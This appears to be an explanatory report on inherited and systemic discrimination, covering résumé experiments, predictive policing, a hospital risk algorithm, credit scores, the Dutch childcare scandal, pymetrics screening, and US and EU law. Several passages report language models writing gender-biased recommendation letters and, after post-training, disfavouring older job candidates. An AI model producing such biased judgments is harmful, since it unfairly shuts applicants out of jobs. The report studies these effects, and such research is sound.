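The total gap in the second employer's hiring rates is 16 percentage points. Ten of those points are direct, because the employer is 10 points less likely to hire a Black applicant than a white applicant with the same record. The other 6 are inherited, because 20 fewer Black applicants per 100 have experience, and experience raises anyone's chance of being hired by 30 points (0.2 × 30 = 6). An ordinary résumé experiment compares identical records, so it would detect only the direct 10 points. If the employer stopped discriminating, it would still hire 6 fewer Black applicants per 100 than white applicants.

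How much of a disparity counts as inherited from earlier decisions depends on which people the researcher compares. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma for transfers between jobs. The company treated Black and white employees with the same education alike, but among employees equally able to do the job, it disadvantaged Black employees because discrimination in schooling had left fewer of them with diplomas. Researchers have to say which comparison they are making, and Bohren and colleagues regard this as part of the definition rather than a technical detail.

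To measure both parts, Bohren and colleagues sent about 1,000 invented job applications to car-parts and car-sales chains. The applicants' names suggested that they were either white or Black, and half of the résumés in each group listed one earlier job.

| Callback rate | White names | Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| One earlier job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

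Employers discriminated most against beginners, who most needed the chance. A survey of 107 hiring managers suggested that callbacks lead to an offer 55% of the time for applicants without experience and 71% of the time for applicants with it.

How much of this carries over depends on the number of jobs nearby. On these figures, one application gives a white beginner a 14% chance of a job and a Black beginner 7%. With eight applications, the median number of openings in the cities studied, the chances are about 70% and 45%, if each application succeeds or fails independently. With 50, nearly everyone finds a job. The gap in experience is therefore widest in places with a moderate number of openings, and the researchers suggest concentrating help for beginners there. At the median, they estimate that nearly half of total discrimination in the second round is inherited from the first.

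That share depends on how one values experience. If everyone makes eight more applications in the second round, about 82% of the white applicants and 62% of the Black applicants get a job. The inherited part of this 20-point gap is about 9 points if one values experience by how much it helps Black applicants, and about 4 points if one values it by how much it helps white applicants. Both methods are legitimate, and their results differ because experience helps Black applicants much more. The researchers discuss the general problem and suggest averaging as one option.

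The findings also call for caution because the researchers chose these firms for having the largest racial gaps in an earlier experiment. In their data, the gap narrows with experience, but this result is only weakly significant. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a large résumé experiment, cites earlier work in which better credentials widened the racial gap in callbacks. Where that happens, a first job would help Black applicants less, and missing it would explain less of the later gap.

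Researchers can also estimate the split from ordinary earnings data. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) puts the direct gap for Black workers at $2,230 a year and the total at $3,740, leaving $1,510 for the inherited part. No chance event created the comparison, so this estimate depends on the researchers having accounted for everything else that affects pay.

### Letters, and managers who knew

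A second experiment by Bohren and colleagues concerned recommendation letters for science and engineering jobs. They gave a language model identical résumés under men's and women's names and had it write the letters. As in letters by human referees, the wording differed: one man "independently spearheaded projects", while a woman "reliably developed and maintained" software. Then 296 hiring managers rated candidates from three sets:

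- men with letters written for men
- women with those same letters, with only the names and pronouns changed
- women with letters written for women

Managers rated the women with the men's letters about as highly as the men. They rated the women with women's letters 0.29 standard deviations below the men on likelihood of hiring, and offered them lower wages. Almost all of the discrimination was therefore inherited from the letters. When the researchers scored the letters for words about ability, leadership and independence, the scores explained hardly any of the gap, so an analyst who adjusted for such words would have missed the letters' role. The experiment shows how such letters affect a candidate's chances, but not how often human referees write them.

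Inherited discrimination can also occur when an earlier decision leaves a person's record blank. In an online experiment, 199 recruiters chose between workers after seeing their scores on a task, and they picked men far more often than women with similar scores. Another 501 managers then saw a worker's score only if a recruiter had picked that worker. Among people with good scores, managers hired men 24 percentage points more often, and 9 of those points came from the missing information. The missing information did not harm women with poor scores and may have helped them slightly. The talented members of the group were therefore harmed most, as in Eidelson's argument about prediction.

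An earlier version of the paper tested whether hiring managers make allowances for past discrimination when they know about it. In the experiment, 208 managers rated four résumés each (Imas 2023, *Systemic Discrimination Iterated Audit*). Some Black applicants had less work experience, in line with the discrimination measured in a previous field experiment, and Bohren and colleagues told the managers this. The managers still rated those applicants lower, which accounted for most of the total racial gap in ratings of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They rated Black and white applicants with the same experience similarly.

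In a follow-up, participants earned money for correctly guessing how many tasks a worker had completed. They knew that the workers' scores were too high for one group and too low for the other, and that the researchers had formed the groups at random. Some participants saw the raw scores and corrected for only part of the bias. Others saw only the first participants' guesses and made no significant correction, apparently because they assumed that someone had already corrected for the bias.

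## What the records of systems in use show

In a laboratory, researchers can tell recruiters exactly how biased a set of scores is. Organisations that use predictive systems rarely know how biased their own data is, and outsiders rarely see the data. A few systems are well documented because researchers obtained the records or a scandal led to official inquiries. Most of these records cover one round of decisions. They can show that a system disadvantages a group, but observing a feedback loop requires following the same people or places into the next round.

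### Patrols in Oakland and Los Angeles

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed Oakland's police records of drug crime into the published version of PredPol's algorithm. The program would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys suggest that people of all races use drugs at similar rates, as The Markup (2021) explains. The records were a poor measure of drug use because they reflected where police had looked for drugs. This is an example of the first of the three routes, in which a false record shapes a later decision.

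In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find extra crime wherever the program sent them, and the program then gave the same places a higher predicted probability of crime. The feedback loop therefore depended on this assumption, and Oakland police never used these predictions on patrol. PredPol replied that it avoids predicting drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*.

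The main field evidence comes from three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm drew the map on randomly chosen days and a human crime analyst drew it on the rest, without officers knowing which. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

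Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on days when an algorithm chose the patrol boxes with arrests on days when analysts chose them. They found no significant difference in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested, either across the police divisions or inside the boxes. Police made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts', but more crime took place there too. Arrests per 100 crimes were similar in two divisions and fell from 14.9 to 8.5 in the third.

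This result is compatible with the Oakland simulation, because the two studies used different data and made different comparisons. Victims usually report burglaries, whereas police mostly learn of drug offences by looking for them. Lum and Isaac also compared the program with an estimate of actual drug use, while the Los Angeles trial compared it with human analysts. Suppose 60% of the people arrested are Latino whether police use the program's map or the analysts' map, although Latino residents commit only 45% of the crimes. The trial would show no difference between the maps, even though the arrests were biased. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge they cannot tell whether arrests were biased to begin with, and say pessimism may be warranted if police used the method on arrests or discretionary crimes.

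The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated in the same divisions, so crimes recorded on either kind of day entered the history behind both kinds of map, and any distortion that built up over the months would have affected both. The Markup describes the study as the work of PredPol's founders, although random assignment limits how far their interests could have shaped the result.

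Victims' reports are safer data than drug arrests, but they can also mislead if people in some districts are more likely to report burglaries. Just Tech's *Predictive Policing Is Still Racist* concludes that training on victims' reports does not seem to make the predictions less biased. The case for accepting that risk depends on how much crime the programs prevent, and the evidence that they prevent it has weakened. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*, a randomised evaluation by the research organisation RAND in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

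### Spending as a measure of illness

American hospitals use predictive programs to choose patients for extra care, such as more frequent appointments and a dedicated nurse. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such program at a large teaching hospital. The program gave each patient a risk score, and patients who reached a threshold score were automatically enrolled in the extra care. At that score, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

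The program was trained to predict the cost of a patient's care in the coming year. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing its accuracy would have revealed little wrong. The error was using cost as a measure of illness. The employer makes a similar error when he reads Ruth's salary correctly but draws a false conclusion about her ability.

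When the researchers trained a model to predict active chronic conditions instead of cost, the Black share of the highest-risk group rose from 14% to 27%. Hellman's principle, Eidelson's argument and the hospital's own goal of finding the patients who needed help most all support this change of label.

Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect of past care on present scores, but did not observe a loop. One could form if patients who miss the programme keep seeing doctors rarely, which would keep their costs and next scores low. But untreated illness can also end in an emergency admission, which would raise both.

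### Borrowers with thin files

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that widely used American credit scores are less precise for historically underserved groups. They traced this mainly to thin credit files, which record few past loans or payments, and much less to how the scoring models use the files. A lender who adjusted the model for each group would therefore gain little precision.

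An imprecise credit score can shut out good borrowers even if it is right on average. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the people have a 4% risk of default and half have a 20% risk, and that a bank lends only to people whose risk is below 10%. If one group has full files, the bank can tell the two halves apart and lends to the safer one. If the other group has files so thin that everyone looks alike, the bank assigns everyone the average risk of 12% and lends to nobody. With a cutoff of 15%, the bank would instead accept everyone with a thin file, including the people it ought to refuse, so thin files do the most harm where lenders are cautious.

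Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would cut disparities in mortgage approval by about half. The estimate comes from a model of the mortgage market, since nobody has tested this in practice. Real differences in income and wealth, such as the 10,000 a year that Ruth lost, could help explain the remaining half.

Thin credit files are an example of the third route, in which nobody sees the outcome. The loop is again inferred, but the inference is a small one, because someone who cannot get a loan cannot build a record of repaying it. Hellman's principle applies only where injustice made the file thin, so it would not cover someone whose file is thin just because she recently arrived in the country.

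### Dutch parents accused of fraud

In the Netherlands, official inquiries were able to trace how early decisions by the tax authority affected families' later lives. The authority paid parents an allowance for childcare and reclaimed it from those it thought had broken the rules. A parliamentary committee reported in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that officials had treated whole groups of parents as suspects and demanded full repayment for small errors. For example, if a mother received 10,000 euros towards childcare but could not prove that she had paid the last 500 euros of her own share, the authority could reclaim the entire 10,000.

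A predictive program helped choose whose applications officials would check. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the program had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as one indicator of risk, and called this discriminatory. It later fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros.

This case involved two of the routes. Officials recorded many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, often without good evidence. A parent with that label, even a false one, could not get an ordinary repayment plan, so the whole debt fell due at once. The debts were real, however they had arisen, and some families lost their savings or their homes. A landlord or bank that later checked their finances would have seen accurate evidence of trouble.

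The inquiries found that one decision about a family led to the next, but they did not measure how much the program's selections affected its later predictions. Such an effect would be likely if the program was trained on the results of past checks, because officials could find errors only in the files they opened.

Hellman's principle applies to the officials who refused repayment plans, because they relied on a label that earlier officials had wrongly applied. The use of citizenship also matters on Eidelson's account, because it concentrated the debts among people with foreign backgrounds. But much of the damage came from the rule requiring full repayment, which would have been harsh even if officials had chosen families at random. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and the Law* (2024), blamed parliament, the government and the courts.

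### Rejection by many employers at once

A person wrongly refused by one employer can try another, but this doesn't help if the other employers use the same program, or programs that make the same mistakes. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, call the result *systemic exclusion*.

Creel and Hellman argue that an employer does not wrong an applicant merely by choosing badly. An employer who hires only people with purple shoelaces harms its own business, but applicants have no general right to have it pursue its interests efficiently. The case is different when many employers adopt the same bad rule. Suppose the few graduates of a certain college in a hiring program's training data happened to be poor employees. If many employers use that program, it may reject every later graduate of the college wherever they apply. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion from so many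 opportunities needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule cannot provide.

Breaking up a dominant supplier may not prevent repeated errors against the same person, because developers often train rival programs on the same few datasets. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to decisions so that an error does not affect the same person every time. Accepting some applicants whom lenders and employers would normally reject, in order to gather information, would have a similar effect.

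Neither of the report's two main moral arguments fully covers this harm. The graduate has suffered bad luck but no injustice, so a second employer who rejects her does not compound an injustice. Graduates of one college are also not a socially salient group. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues treat patterned inequality and systemic exclusion as related complaints about how a society structures opportunities, and the two coincide when the people shut out mostly belong to one race or sex.

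*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) has the best data so far on how often this happens. It covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by pymetrics, a company that has applicants play online games measuring traits such as willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trains a model on the game play of at least 50 current employees. It then uses the model to decide which applicants to recommend, and employers usually reject the rest.

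Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.9, which passes the American *four-fifths rule* that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. But opposite disparities in individual jobs can cancel out in the total. Suppose one job accepts 60 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants, while another accepts 40 and 70. Each group gets 100 acceptances out of 200, although the first job fails the rule by accepting Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model, but when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, about 11% failed the rule for Black applicants. Those positions received 26% of all Black applicants' applications.

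The data also contain a direct link between early and later decisions. The company keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them for any other job it screens. If someone plays badly once, that result is used in their applications to all employers that screen through the company for most of a year.

Three other studies measure how often separate systems fail the same person:

- Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, tested commercial programs that recognise speech, faces and the mood of a text.
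- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had language models rank real résumés for simulated firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter.
- Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten language models choose between pairs of invented candidates.

The third column below gives the exclusion rate expected if each system decided independently. The rate for job applicants is rough because it assumes that every position rejects the average 41.8% of applicants.

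| Who faced the systems | What counts as exclusion | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings of spoken digits, three commercial programs | All three get the digit wrong | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Real applicants to four pymetrics positions | No recommendation from any | about 3% | 10% |
| Real résumés, 20 simulated firms | No interview anywhere | 0.3% | about 20% |
| Invented candidates, ten language models | At least nine models usually prefer the rival | about 1% | 17.3% |

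Twenty careful recruiters would also reject many of the same people, because some applicants are weaker, so their decisions would not be statistically independent. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the results of an earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large firms, closely match what independence would predict. But that experiment used résumés designed to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that lead employers to agree. The comparison therefore does not establish how much of the extra rejection at pymetrics comes from sharing a supplier.

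Improving one system may do little for the people whom every system fails. Toups and colleagues followed commercial systems from 2020 to 2022. Cases that a system's two rivals also got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected, but only about 10% of the errors it did correct.

Applicants can avoid being rejected everywhere by applying widely. When Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 people through 495 of the company's models, every person got a recommendation from at least 52. In a more realistic simulation, in which people applied to jobs that attracted similar applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of universal rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

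### Employers who use language models

Language models could make these patterns more common, because a few companies' models can screen applicants for any job without special training. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, even when the models come from different companies. An employer that switches to a better model may therefore make the same mistakes as its competitors.

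Bone and colleagues compared each model before and after *post-training*, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. The exclusion rate rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase came from agreement about skills, degrees and past jobs, which is what an employer would want. But eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates. After post-training, exclusion averaged 20.1% for candidates over 45 and 14.5% for those under 35.

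These were small open models choosing between short profiles, so the percentages are a poor guide to what employers' systems do. The direction of the change for older candidates is more informative because it appeared in models from many developers. If employers' systems share it, older applicants could face a more uniform pattern than differing human prejudices would produce.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises a good objection to the worry about firms sharing a ranking program. It notes that a firm ranks only the candidates who remain after other firms have hired. Suppose three firms each have one job and four people apply. If the firms share one ranking, they hire the top three and the fourth person gets no job. One person also goes without a job if each firm uses its own ranking, because there are still only three jobs.

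A shared ranking can, however, change who goes without a job over time. If the same four people compete again the next year under the same ranking, the same person loses. If each of the four is equally likely to lose each year, a given person has a one in 16 chance of losing two years in a row. Kroft and colleagues found in a résumé experiment that long unemployment makes employers less willing to call applicants back, so repeated rejection could turn an error in the shared ranking into a lasting disadvantage. None of these hiring studies followed people long enough to test this.

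### American law since April 2025

Disparate impact law is the main US legal check on rules that carry earlier disadvantages forward, and the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has since abandoned these cases, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department rescinded its own rule in July 2026.

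For employment, the most important change is in the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) explains that, besides weakening the business-necessity test, the opinion would require a claimant to show that the employer's practice, and not outside factors, caused the disparity. That requirement could defeat the cases Hellman has in mind. If fewer Black applicants have a diploma because of unequal schools, an employer could argue that the schools caused the disparity and the diploma rule only passed it on.

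The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has also withdrawn guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*. The guidance addressed both compounding injustice and patterned inequality. It discouraged employers from automatically holding an earlier official decision against someone, because relying on such records disproportionately excludes Black and Hispanic applicants. In July 2026 the EEOC voted to scrap the EEO-1 report, in which larger employers state the race and sex of their staff each year, and opened the plan to public comment. *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026) opposes the plan. The EEO-1 report serves Eidelson's concern with patterned inequality because it records the pattern but not its history.

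Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and neither an executive order nor a Justice Department opinion can repeal it. Workers can still sue, and judges can reject the department's reading. The Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs* stands, as does its 2015 ruling that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed an age discrimination claim over screening software, *Mobley v. Workday*, to proceed as a collective action. The plaintiff says that more than 100 employers rejected him through Workday's platform, so the case tests how the law handles repeated rejection.

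An Illinois law in force since January 2026 bars employers from using artificial intelligence in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups. California applied its employment rules to automated decision systems in October 2025. New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of hiring software, but Bommasani and colleagues warn that the city's official guidance appears to let auditors merge data from different employers and jobs. An audit of pymetrics that merged data this way would have found the ratio of 0.9 and missed the positions that failed.

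All these rules compare groups, so they address Eidelson's concern most directly. A claimant need not show that a past injustice produced the disparity. The rules also address Hellman's concern when the disparity has an unjust history and the employer's justification is weak. They do not help someone whom every program rejects for a reason unrelated to a protected trait.

### The European rule on feedback loops

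Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after their release. Developers must remove or minimise the risk that biased results from such a system shape the data it later uses, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. The Commission's *AI Act* lists sorting job applications and credit scoring among the high-risk uses.

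The clause would have applied to these uses from August 2026, but EU Regulation 2026/1744 postponed it to 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes mainly provide more time.

The clause fits well when a lender's model retrains on its own loans or a hiring program learns from the people it selected. It is less useful where a model stays fixed after release, as each pymetrics model can while still rejecting the same person repeatedly. It also concerns a system's own outputs. The bank that refused Ruth used a salary that another company had set, so the outputs of the bank's system had not influenced its input.

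Within one system, the clause can address Hellman's concern by keeping an unjust decision from becoming a reason for the next one. It can address Eidelson's if the biased outputs mainly affect a socially salient group. But the clause is worded to cover biased outputs, and the harder cases involve accurate ones. A model that correctly predicts that poorly paid women default more often may satisfy Article 15, even if a lender uses it to refuse them loans because earlier employers paid them poorly.
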